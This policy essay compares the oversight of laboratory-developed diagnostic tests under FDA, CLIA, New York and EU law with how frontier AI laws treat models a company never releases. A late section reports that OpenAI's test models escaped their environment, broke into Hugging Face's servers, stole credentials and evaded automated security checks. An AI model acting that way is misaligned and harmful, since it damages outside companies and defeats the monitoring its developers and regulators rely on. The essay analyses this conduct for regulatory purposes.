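| A laboratory interprets its results with software that it wrote | Unclear |

Jordan's definition of an LDT mentions "a single clinical laboratory", but as Papagiannopoulos points out, the opinion does not explain what happens when several organizations share the work. OvaSure, the ovarian cancer test that LabCorp offered but did not develop, would raise this problem today. Ropes & Gray doubts that FDA could do much about such tests. If a test is a service, it remains one however many companies contributed to it. That follows from Jordan's reasoning, but it would give laboratories more freedom than they had under enforcement discretion, which FDA never extended to tests like OvaSure. FDA can still regulate chemicals that a test's designer ships to the laboratory, because they are components, but a designer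 that sends only a written procedure may not be selling anything FDA can regulate.

Chemicals that a laboratory mixes for its own use are also a hard case. Congress included "in vitro reagent" in the definition of a device, and a homemade reagent is as physical as a purchased one. FDA might therefore claim authority over the reagent even though it has none over the test. The agency seems very unlikely to do so, but the possibility shows that "physical" and "sold" are different requirements and that the ruling relies on both.

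More is at stake with companion diagnostics, which identify the patients who should receive a particular drug. FDA has approved some of these as devices even though one laboratory runs the test and nobody sells a kit. Ropes & Gray thinks the ruling calls FDA's authority over them into question. If LDTs are not devices, FDA would apparently also have no power to make laboratories seek authorization for tests in the next pandemic, the way it did for COVID-19 tests. Laboratories could start testing sooner, but FDA would not check their data.

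Software is the hardest case, because it is not obviously a physical thing even when a company sells it. Arnold & Porter expects FDA to keep regulating some software that analyzes medical information, depending on its intended use, and possibly software inside a laboratory's own test. Papagiannopoulos thinks companies could use Jordan's reasoning to resist FDA's oversight of diagnostic software and AI in clinics. *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), which Jordan cited for the meaning of "article", would help them. In that case a federal appeals court held that digital files were not "articles" under a trade law, because articles are material things. FDA told Jordan that its rule did not depend on any power over intangible devices, so the question remains open for another court.

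## Certifying the laboratory, or exempting it on conditions

Since the Texas ruling, CLIA has been the main federal law on LDTs. Under CLIA, CMS certifies a laboratory and then relies on it to choose and check its own tests.

Congress passed CLIA because some laboratories were doing careless work. Kaitlin Sundling's *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (2026), a pathologist's appeal for stronger rules, traces the law to negligence in the 1970s and 1980s, especially at laboratories that read Pap tests for cervical cancer. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on cut-rate "Pap mills" whose staff had incentives to rush. The Pap test worked, but these laboratories were reading it badly. CLIA's workload limits and quality checks suited that problem, but they do much less about a test that doesn't work even when a laboratory runs it carefully.

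### A useless test under CLIA

Suppose a laboratory in Ohio in good faith builds the test from FDA's example, a blood test for Alzheimer's disease that accurately detects an irrelevant protein.

The laboratory first needs a CLIA certificate. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *The Future of Lab Compliance* explains that CLIA covers facilities that test human samples to diagnose, prevent or treat disease. LDTs fall into its high-complexity category, which has the strictest staffing rules. The laboratory can choose to be inspected by the government or by an approved private body, such as the College of American Pathologists. CMS bases its fee on how many tests the laboratory runs and in how many fields, according to its rule in the Federal Register (2023). Once the laboratory has a certificate for the right field, it can add the Alzheimer's test without asking CMS.

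The laboratory also needs a qualified director. A doctoral scientist who directs high-complexity testing must be certified by an HHS-approved board, and CMS also requires two years of relevant training or experience. The director must ensure that the laboratory's methods can give results good enough for patient care. This duty is the closest CLIA comes to a check on clinical validity, and it depends on the director's own judgment.

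The laboratory then validates the test. For an unmodified FDA-reviewed kit, it would only have to confirm that it could match the manufacturer's performance figures, but for its own test it must establish those figures itself. In a letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) lists what laboratories must document:

- accuracy;
- precision, or how closely repeated measurements agree;
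- the range of values the test can report;
- the range to expect in healthy people;
- analytical sensitivity, or how little of the substance the test can detect; and
- analytical specificity, or how well it avoids confusing that substance with others.

The Alzheimer's test could do well on all six, because they all concern the protein and none concerns the disease.

Proficiency testing adds an outside check, because the laboratory does not know what is in the samples it receives. Nearly 36,000 laboratories were enrolled in approved programs in 2022, according to the American Hospital Association's *Rule would update proficiency testing requirements for CLIA laboratories*. But CLIA requires these programs only for substances on a list. When CMS (2019) proposed adding 29 substances, its criteria included whether test materials already existed, how many programs could supply them, and how many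 patients took the tests. A new test offered by only one laboratory would do badly on those criteria, so the outside check is least likely to cover the most unusual LDTs. For unlisted substances, the laboratory must check its accuracy at least twice a year but can choose the method.

Inspectors visit about every two years. They look at records, staff and validation data, usually after the laboratory has begun testing patients. They can't study every test closely. If a laboratory had 67 LDTs, the New York average, and one was faulty, an inspector who examined ten at random would have an 85% chance of missing it.

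The inspector records any problems on a form, and the laboratory generally has ten days to respond, often with a plan to correct them. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Recent CLIA updates* reports that since June 2025 CMS has released these forms to the public within 14 days after the laboratory receives them. CMS used to hold them for up to 90 days after an inspection, or until it had approved the laboratory's response. Faster publication helps doctors who want to know about a laboratory, though the form doesn't cover tests that the inspectors did not examine.

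CMS can impose fines, a plan of correction or on-site monitoring on a laboratory that breaks the rules. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Fees* (2022) calls these alternative sanctions. CMS can also limit, suspend or revoke the laboratory's certificate, as it did at Theranos. But the Ohio laboratory has broken no rule. It measured the protein well, kept good records and employed a qualified director. The rules did not require anyone outside the laboratory to ask whether the protein predicts Alzheimer's, or to look at the test at all before the first patient took it.

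### A state and a payer that look at the evidence

New York would review the link to Alzheimer's before letting the Ohio laboratory test samples from the state. Arnold & Porter describes the state's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program as a long-standing model for this kind of review. The laboratory could refuse samples from New York and keep operating everywhere else, but it would lose a market of nearly 20 million people.

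The program is good evidence that a regulator can review LDTs one by one without calling them devices. It also shows that review takes work from both the laboratories and the regulator, given how many first applications New York could not approve. A national version would need many more reviewers, but it could start with New York's methods.

Medicare also reviews evidence, but to decide what to pay for. In a program called MolDX, Medicare contractors assess molecular tests, such as those that look for mutations in DNA. Arnold & Porter note that the assessment covers clinical utility as well as clinical validity. Clinical utility is whether using the result helps the patient, which can be harder to show. For example, a test might correctly identify people who will develop an untreatable disease without changing their care.

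If a laboratory fails this assessment, Medicare won't pay for the test, but the laboratory may still run it and sell it to patients who pay for themselves or whose insurers require less evidence. Medicare also saves money when it refuses to cover a test, so its reviewers may be too strict with some useful ones. Still, a laboratory that depends on Medicare patients has a strong reason to gather evidence that CLIA doesn't require.

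### An exemption written into European law

The European Union regulates diagnostic tests under Regulation 2017/746. Hospitals and other health institutions may make tests for their own use, and the law counts these tests as devices. Article 5(5) exempts them from most of the regulation, including review by an outside body, if the institution meets certain conditions. The conditions take effect in stages:

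| What the health institution must do | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and not transfer the test to another legal entity | May 26, 2022 |
| Make and use the test under a suitable quality management system | May 26, 2024 |
| Run its laboratory to the international standard EN ISO 15189 or the national rules that apply | May 26, 2024 |
| Give national authorities information on request, including its reasons for making, changing and using the test | May 26, 2024 |
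| Publish a declaration that identifies the test and explains any general requirement it does not fully meet | May 26, 2024 |
| For the highest-risk tests, document the design, manufacture and performance in detail, and follow that documentation (countries may extend this to other tests) | May 26, 2024 |
| Review experience from clinical use and correct problems | May 26, 2024 |
| Justify in its records why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs well enough | December 31, 2030 |

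The exemption does not cover tests made "on an industrial scale". National authorities may also inspect the institutions and restrict particular types of test.

EU lawmakers have postponed the condition about equivalent tests twice, first to May 2028 and then to the end of 2030. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider revision of the regulation that would loosen the rules for in-house tests, so the condition may never take effect in its present form.

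A European hospital that meets the conditions in Article 5(5) is obeying the law, whereas FDA considered American laboratories to be violating the law even while it chose not to enforce it against them. Judge Jordan's objection about fifty years of unprosecuted crime would not apply to Article 5(5), because lawmakers clearly covered in-house tests and excused them from most duties. In return, the hospital must, among other things, provide a public record of its tests, which FDA never had for LDTs.

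The ban on industrial-scale manufacture addresses the problem of a single laboratory serving a whole country, which FDA's definition of an LDT never did. A European institution operating at that scale might lose the exemption, but the limit is uncertain because the regulation does not define "industrial scale".

European authorities still rely heavily on the hospital's own judgment. A hospital offering the Alzheimer's test would have to declare that the test meets the performance requirements, including clinical performance, but no outsider would need to check the declaration before patients took the test. Unlike under CLIA, a false or careless declaration would break the law, and an authority could act on it without finding any fault in the laboratory work.

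A statutory exemption is also slower to change. FDA could have revised its exemptions through guidance, while the EU has had to amend its regulation each time it moved a deadline. The slower process protects hospitals from sudden reversals, but it makes a badly drafted condition hard to fix.

### Dunn's bill

On May 19, 2026, Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, introduced the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*. The bill would put LDTs under an expanded CLIA and declare that they are not devices. The VITAL Act would also have kept FDA from regulating LDTs, but Dunn's bill would add several new duties for laboratories.

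Starting two years after enactment, the bill would bar laboratories from running an LDT for patients without "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". A laboratory would have to document its evidence of clinical validity but would judge that evidence itself. The bill's generous list of acceptable evidence includes both case histories and clinical validation studies, and a laboratory may rely on just one kind. The makers of the Alzheimer's test could probably find a few patients with both the disease and a high level of the protein to cite as case histories.

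Laboratories could also ask an outside reviewer to confirm that a test meets the standard. HHS would approve the reviewers, who would have 60 days to decide. New York's approval or a favorable MolDX assessment would automatically count as confirmation. FDA could act as a reviewer too, but it would have to apply the bill's standard instead of its own device rules and charge no more than it does for a 510(k) application.

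Outside review would be voluntary but rewarded. A confirmed test would have the same standing in national Medicare coverage decisions as one that FDA had cleared or approved. Drug companies could rely on it as a companion diagnostic. HHS could not demand that the laboratory prove the test's validity again unless the laboratory promoted the test for another purpose.

The weakness is that a laboratory could shop for a lenient reviewer without HHS learning of some earlier refusals. If a reviewer found that a test probably endangered patients, or had no credible evidence behind it, the laboratory would have time to respond. If the test still failed, the reviewer would have to tell HHS, unless the laboratory stopped the test within ten days. For a less serious failure, the reviewer would have to tell only the laboratory, which could try another reviewer at any time. Dunn did anticipate another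 conflict of interest. HHS would have to write rules for organizations that review tests while also accrediting laboratories or running proficiency testing, as the College of American Pathologists might.

The bill's disclosure rules are stronger. Laboratories would list every clinical LDT in a central database with a public website, giving its purpose and a summary of its performance. For a new test without outside confirmation, the laboratory would also have to summarize the evidence of clinical validity within 30 days after the first clinical use. The Alzheimer's test might still reach patients, but a skeptical researcher could find it and read the summary of its evidence.

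Laboratories would also have five days to report an inaccurate result that seemed to have caused a death or posed an imminent threat to public health. They would report other serious harm every quarter. It is unclear whether the Alzheimer's test would ever trigger a report, because the duty applies to an "undetected inaccurate result" and the laboratory could argue that it measured the protein correctly.

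If HHS had specific scientific concerns about a test, it could demand an explanation. The laboratory would have 45 days to answer, and HHS would have 45 more to decide. If the problem looked fixable, the laboratory could get another 60 days and HHS another 30. A test in question could therefore stay in use for three to six months after HHS first asked about it. If HHS decided against the laboratory, the laboratory would have to stop the test and get an outside reviewer's confirmation before restarting it. HHS could not delegate the decision to FDA.

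Dunn would also settle two questions that the Texas court left open. A test run at several laboratories with the same corporate owner would still count as an LDT. But a company that sold a written testing procedure to other companies' laboratories would be selling a diagnostic product that FDA could regulate, even if it shipped nothing physical.

Laboratories have been cautiously positive. Jonathan Genzen (2026), chief medical officer of ARUP Laboratories, called the bill "an intriguing step forward". Arnold & Porter wrote in July that its chances depended on whether it attracted more cosponsors, a committee hearing and a Senate companion bill. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, Dunn or a colleague will have to introduce it again.

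### CMS asks for advice, then proposes to relax a rule

CMS can also change its CLIA regulations, which date mainly from 1992, without waiting for Congress. On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a request for information about updating the regulations. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on diagnostics policy, stresses that this was not a proposed rule and did not commit the agencies to writing one. The comment period closed on September 14.

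The agencies asked about breath tests, cybersecurity, the use of AI in interpreting results and, according to the National Law Review, how laboratories validate LDTs. They also asked whether a facility that only analyzes data needs a CLIA certificate. For example, one company might sequence a patient's DNA and send the file to another company that decides which mutations matter. The second company never handles a sample, but its mistake could put the patient on the wrong drug. Dunn's bill would treat the second company as a laboratory if the data came with information identifying the patient.

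In its response, the Association for Molecular Pathology asked CMS to amend the regulations "to explicitly require clinical laboratories to establish the clinical validity" of their tests. In court, the association had argued that CLIA's phrase "valid and reliable" already covered clinical validity. These positions are compatible, because a statute can authorize a requirement that the agency has never put in its regulations. But if the regulations already contained the requirement, the association would not need to ask for it. The association therefore largely concedes the gap that FDA described, while proposing that laboratories fill it themselves. It says that molecular laboratories already confirm clinical validity in practice, and the new rule would require little more of those that do.

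In *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), the College of American Pathologists called for a balance between patient safety, innovation and the burden on laboratories. Sundling wanted CMS to close the loopholes in LDT oversight, regulate laboratories' use of AI thoroughly and bring back the committee that advised the government on CLIA. She also warned that ASCP, a pathology society, expected CMS to propose deregulation next.

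In October CMS proposed to drop the board certification requirement for doctoral scientists who direct high-complexity laboratories. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM, 2026) strongly opposed the change, and Targeted News Service carried a professor's letter against it on November 9. The proposal is probably at least part of the deregulation that ASCP expected.

A director's credentials matter more under CLIA than they would under product review, because CLIA relies more on the director's judgment. In its letter, the Association for Molecular Pathology credits the board certification of directors, together with CLIA and accreditation, for the quality of laboratory testing. ADLM also supports oversight through CLIA and opposed FDA's 2024 rule as duplicative. If CMS removes the board certification requirement, it will weaken one of the protections that laboratories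 have cited in arguing against FDA oversight.

### CLIA as a model for AI in hospitals

Reece, Weissman and Herman want hospitals to oversee clinical AI much as laboratories oversee tests. Herman directs a hospital's endocrinology laboratory, so he has firsthand experience of CLIA. According to Penn LDI, they argue that FDA's system suits products that stay the same, while an AI tool's performance can change with the patients and data it is used on. A hospital may record a diagnosis differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data, or later change its own records system. FDA could therefore approve a tool correctly without knowing how well it works at that hospital.

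Besides an accountable person in each hospital and constant local checks, they would copy CLIA's outside reviews and tiers of oversight. More complex or potentially harmful tools would get more supervision, much as a cancer test needs more than a pregnancy test. Herman would also make companies that host clinical AI take some responsibility, as commercial laboratories do under CLIA.

This is a sensible way to handle local variation, but it assumes that hospitals can find people qualified to take charge. Laboratory medicine has boards that certify directors and decades of experience in training them. Weissman himself said that medicine then had only about a year and a half of experience with generative AI, and that even many experts don't know how the programs work.

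The proposal also assumes that a hospital can tell when a tool is wrong. A laboratory can test a sample with a known amount of protein every morning and see within the hour whether the result is correct. If a tool predicts which patients will deteriorate, the hospital must wait to see who does, and doctors may prevent the deterioration by acting on the prediction. If a tool summarizes a patient's visit, two doctors might disagree about what the summary should have included.

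Small hospitals would have trouble even with clear answers. Suppose a tool normally detects 80% of cases of a condition, and a hospital sees ten cases a month. The tool would catch six or fewer in about 12% of months by chance alone. The hospital could conclude very little from one bad month, and it might need many months of data to notice that the detection rate had fallen to 60%. Hospitals could pool their results, but if the tool performs differently at each one, a failure at one hospital might not show in the pooled figure.

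CLIA's gap in clinical validity would also carry over unless the new rules closed it. A hospital could show that an alarm for a dangerous infection goes off when its designers intended, without showing that the alarm helps doctors treat anyone sooner. Herman concedes that CLIA is imperfect but says that "the oversight is so much higher than in most of medicine". The proposal also leaves open who would pay for the staff and the checks, and its supporters expect resistance from companies that sell electronic records systems.

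## How AI laws treat systems that are never released

A laboratory needs a CLIA certificate because it tests patients' samples, whether or not it sells test kits. Frontier AI laws can similarly impose duties on a developer because of its in-house activities, or they can impose them only once it supplies a model to someone else. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have combined the two approaches, so a law may cover an unreleased model for some purposes but not for others.

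Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states would let developers meet some duties by following any substantially equivalent federal standards.

### "Deploy" and "use it extensively internally"

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train, or start to train, models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can therefore come under the law before anyone has used its model. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million.

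The duty outsiders are most likely to notice is publishing a transparency report, which a developer must do later, when it deploys a new model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself never has to publish the report.

SB 53 deals with internal use separately. Kwon and Casper, who compared the main AI laws section by section in January 2026, identify four duties for large developers:

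- They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.
- They must review their risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
- They must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use.
- When they report a critical safety incident, they must say whether it involved internal use.

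The second duty is the hardest to apply, because the law does not define "extensively". Suppose 30 researchers try a new model for two months, and the company then gives it to 3,000 employees. The model is surely in extensive use by then, but the company could argue either way about the first two months. The number of users would also be a poor measure of risk, since those 30 researchers might be using the model to write training code for its successor. Kwon and Casper suggest other measures, such as how long staff use the model and how heavily they rely on its output.

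New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendment became law in March 2026. The act's provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's and also leave "extensively" undefined. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

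### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois enacted its own frontier law, S.B. 315, in mid-2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as a coordinated set with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. If so, Illinois should treat an unreleased model much as California does. The model would be exempt from the duties that begin with deployment but subject to the rules on internal risk. The main difference is that Illinois also requires an audit.

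*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, treats transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason not to write detailed technical requirements into a statute, but transparency works less well for in-house systems. If a company misdescribes a public model, customers and outside researchers can find out by using it, but nobody outside the company can check an in-house model this way.

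An audit could make up for some of that, but how much depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. They would learn little about an unreleased model from the company's written procedures alone, but might learn a great deal if they could also question staff and examine test records.

### Europe and a company's "own use"

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model and an AI system. Roughly, the model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with the software and tools that people need to use it. Article 55 contains the strictest duties for frontier developers. It requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models.

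Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service. For models, the article mentions only placing on the market, which means supplying the model in the EU for the first time as part of a business. A company that keeps a model in-house has not placed it on the market.

The argument for covering in-house models anyway has two steps. First, "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use" in the EU, so a company that gives its engineers in Dublin a coding assistant built on an unreleased model has arguably put a system into service. Second, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market" under Recital 97, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles.

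Kwon and Casper conclude that this route would bring most in-house models doing real work under the Act, because a company has to connect a model to tools and computers before its staff can use it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, sets out four routes by which the Act could cover in-house models and tests them against the Act's exceptions.

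Two of those exceptions concern research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development, but only before a company places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. On the broad reading, this exclusion ends once employees start using the system for their work. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, models built to study safety problems, but not a system that helps a company develop its next commercial model.

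The narrow reading gives more weight to the articles. In EU law, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the article leaves out, and Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting a model into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97 itself, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

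Whether a model qualifies for the exception depends largely on what counts as essential. The exception would probably cover a model that sorts the company's invoices, but probably not one that writes most of the code for the company's products, even if no customer ever used that model.

The company's own use must also be in the EU, so a developer in California could avoid meeting this condition by withholding a new model from its European staff until release. The Act also covers some systems outside the EU if their output is used in the EU, but that provision refers to systems, not models, so applying it to a model would again depend on the recital.

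The broad reading is more convincing for a model that European employees already depend on. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The narrow reading is more convincing for a prototype that the company is still testing, since Article 2(8) explicitly excludes testing. EU lawmakers were much clearer about hospitals' in-house diagnostic tests, which they addressed directly in Article 5(5) of the EU regulation on diagnostic tests.

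Many developers, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. This helps with models that are used in-house before they go on sale, but it may not help with models that are never sold, because the Code covers only models already within the Act's scope.

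### What developers must report

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Confidential summary of risk assessments, every three months | No regular summary, but signatories of the Code give the AI Office a high-level account of their safety procedures |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
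| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| When the developer owes a report on a particular model | On deployment | On deployment | On placing the model on the market |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. California also lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule for its summaries of internal use. In all three places, developers must report on a particular model only when they release it, so regulators may receive the least detail about the models that nobody else can examine.

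Developers base the regular summaries they send to California and New York on their own assessments. Neither state requires a developer to include its test data, methods or logs of what went wrong. A developer that looked hard for problems could send a more alarming summary than one that barely looked.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper find three gaps that could let in-house systems avoid the oversight lawmakers intended: unclear scope, one-time assessment of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information.

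Lawmakers could make the scope clearer partly through better drafting, for instance by defining "extensively". But Kwon and Casper also describe a difficulty that better drafting would not remove. An engineer who uses an in-house model to write code is doing ordinary work, but may also be producing data that the company uses to improve the model. If the law exempts this as research, a company could call almost any internal use research, but regulating it could burden small, useful experiments with the same rules.

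This gap has narrowed a little since January 2026. New York completed its amendment, and Illinois became the third state with a frontier law. But the new laws follow California's approach, so they extend coverage but do little to clarify it. In Europe, lawyers have developed the arguments further, but companies still have no definite answer.

One-time assessment suits a product that stays the same after its release. A developer can retrain an in-house model, give it new tools or connect it to other models at any time, because no customers need a stable version. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily through February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although nobody judged any single change important enough to report.

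For example, if a company reassesses a model only when a single update improves its score on some test by at least 5%, ten updates of 4% each would raise the score by 48% (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48) without triggering a reassessment.

State law lets developers set their own criteria for when a modified model requires new disclosures. The EU Code is better because it lists events, such as access to additional tools, as possible reasons to update a model's report, but the developer still decides whether a change is "material". This gap does not seem to have narrowed much since January. The Illinois audits may improve each check, but a model can still change between audits.

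Regulators' lack of information makes the other two gaps harder to detect. Regulators can usually learn about a public model from the news, but they may not know an in-house model exists unless the developer or an employee tells them. They may also lack the power to demand records until they can show that the law covers the company. Kwon and Casper found the clearest example of this circular problem in a federal bill that would let officials request a developer's code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

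New York and California each have a useful approach that the other lacks. New York requires large developers to register and to renew the registration every two years, which shows the state which developers to ask but not which models to ask about. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation.

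Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify what developers told California or New York, so the audits in Illinois are the clearest improvement since they wrote. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes a more favorable view of California's SB 53, describing a system that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents, which suggests that the state has so far relied more on trust than on verification.

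### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing in-house broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, attributes the breach mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how good the models were at hacking. The company reports that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

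OpenAI's models ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused Hugging Face users' login details and got into one other outside service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, and its report describes no physical injuries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the breach the most severe activity of this kind that the company had found from its models.

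| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw a model using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that models had compromised an internal service and took it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | The models broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
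| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report |

Hugging Face therefore learned of OpenAI's role about a week after the breach ended. It had told the public about the breach five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI acted quickly once it made the connection, informing Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. But nobody outside OpenAI could have acted on the warnings in May and June, and the company concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

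OpenAI investigated the breach itself and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check important findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, also worked with OpenAI to assess the models' behavior and published their own report. According to The Next Web, they found that the models evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding notice by people. OpenAI commissioned these outside assessments voluntarily, and they are more informative than anything the reporting laws would have required.

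### Whether anyone had to be told

California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" makes that answer understandable. It covers four kinds of event:

| Kind of event | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | No |
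| A catastrophic risk comes about, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No sign of harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

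The last category excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, which is slightly different from deceiving OpenAI. Models that evaded security checks and broke into another company had arguably shown the increased risk that the law describes, but one could also argue that evading an automated check is not necessarily deception. The state's conclusion is defensible, but it means that California's AI safety law does not always require a developer to report that it lost control of a model and the model broke into another company.

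The injury requirement is the main obstacle. It makes sense for a law meant to avoid too many trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which are often the most useful reports a safety regulator can get. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. In November, Newsom proposed stronger rules, which are not yet law.

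SB 53's summaries of internal use would probably not have warned the state in time either. They cover assessments of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could reasonably have thought that a model using the internet without permission in May posed no such risk. If a developer sends its summaries at the end of June and September, the whole breach could happen between the two. The law also doesn't define "internal use", so whether a hacking test counts is debatable, though it would be odd if it did not, since the models were running on the company's computers for its own purposes.

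New York's duties had not taken effect in July. If they had, and if OpenAI had owed a report, the report would have been due by July 23, 72 hours after OpenAI linked its models to the breach. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4. But New York follows California's approach to critical safety incidents, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. Illinois had only recently enacted its law.

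Coverage is most doubtful in the EU. The Next Web pointed to a gap in Article 55, whose duties begin when a company places a model on the market, because OpenAI never placed its research prototype on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

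GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the breach may explain why the two accounts differ. If OpenAI was already supplying that model in Europe, the company had a reason to report the breach under Article 55, whatever the prototype's status. The Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would then have ended on July 25. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply to it, because the company was testing it and nobody had put it into service.

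That argument has a weakness, because Article 2(8)'s exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and these models reached real companies' computers. But OpenAI meant to run the test in isolation, and an accidental escape is not obviously a real-world test under the Act. Recital 97's exception for purely internal processes fits even less well, because it depends on the developer knowing what its model will affect. A process can be purely internal when the company classifies it and involve another company's servers two days later.

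### Investigators with older laws

State attorneys general turned to other powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. A coalition that included the Pennsylvania Attorney General demanded more transparency. OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, but Pennsylvania's announcement mistakenly described it as a model that OpenAI had "released", perhaps because officials assumed that a dangerous product must be on the market.

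California sued OpenAI on November 16 under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants a court order, repayment of losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

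The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. When the office asked for details, according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew of and supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it had published detailed findings, notified affected organizations and engaged constructively with the office. It objected that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

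The court has not tested these allegations, and "lost control" could mean anything from a model ignoring an instruction to one breaking into another company. But the dispute supports Kwon and Casper's concern about information. Even with a frontier AI law in force, a subpoena and a publicly known breach, California's attorney general complained of not knowing what else had happened inside the company.

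## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

California's attorney general complained of being unable to see what OpenAI was doing in-house, and FDA had the same trouble with laboratories. The history of LDTs suggests an argument about how lawmakers could avoid the problem with AI:

1. Rules that apply when a company sells a product miss the same product when its maker uses it in-house.
2. In-house use can harm people outside the company.
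3. If lawmakers leave in-house use alone without a written decision, it grows, and people come to depend on the arrangement.
4. An agency cannot easily end the arrangement later by reinterpreting an old law.

Therefore, lawmakers should decide expressly, and early, how the law treats internal use.

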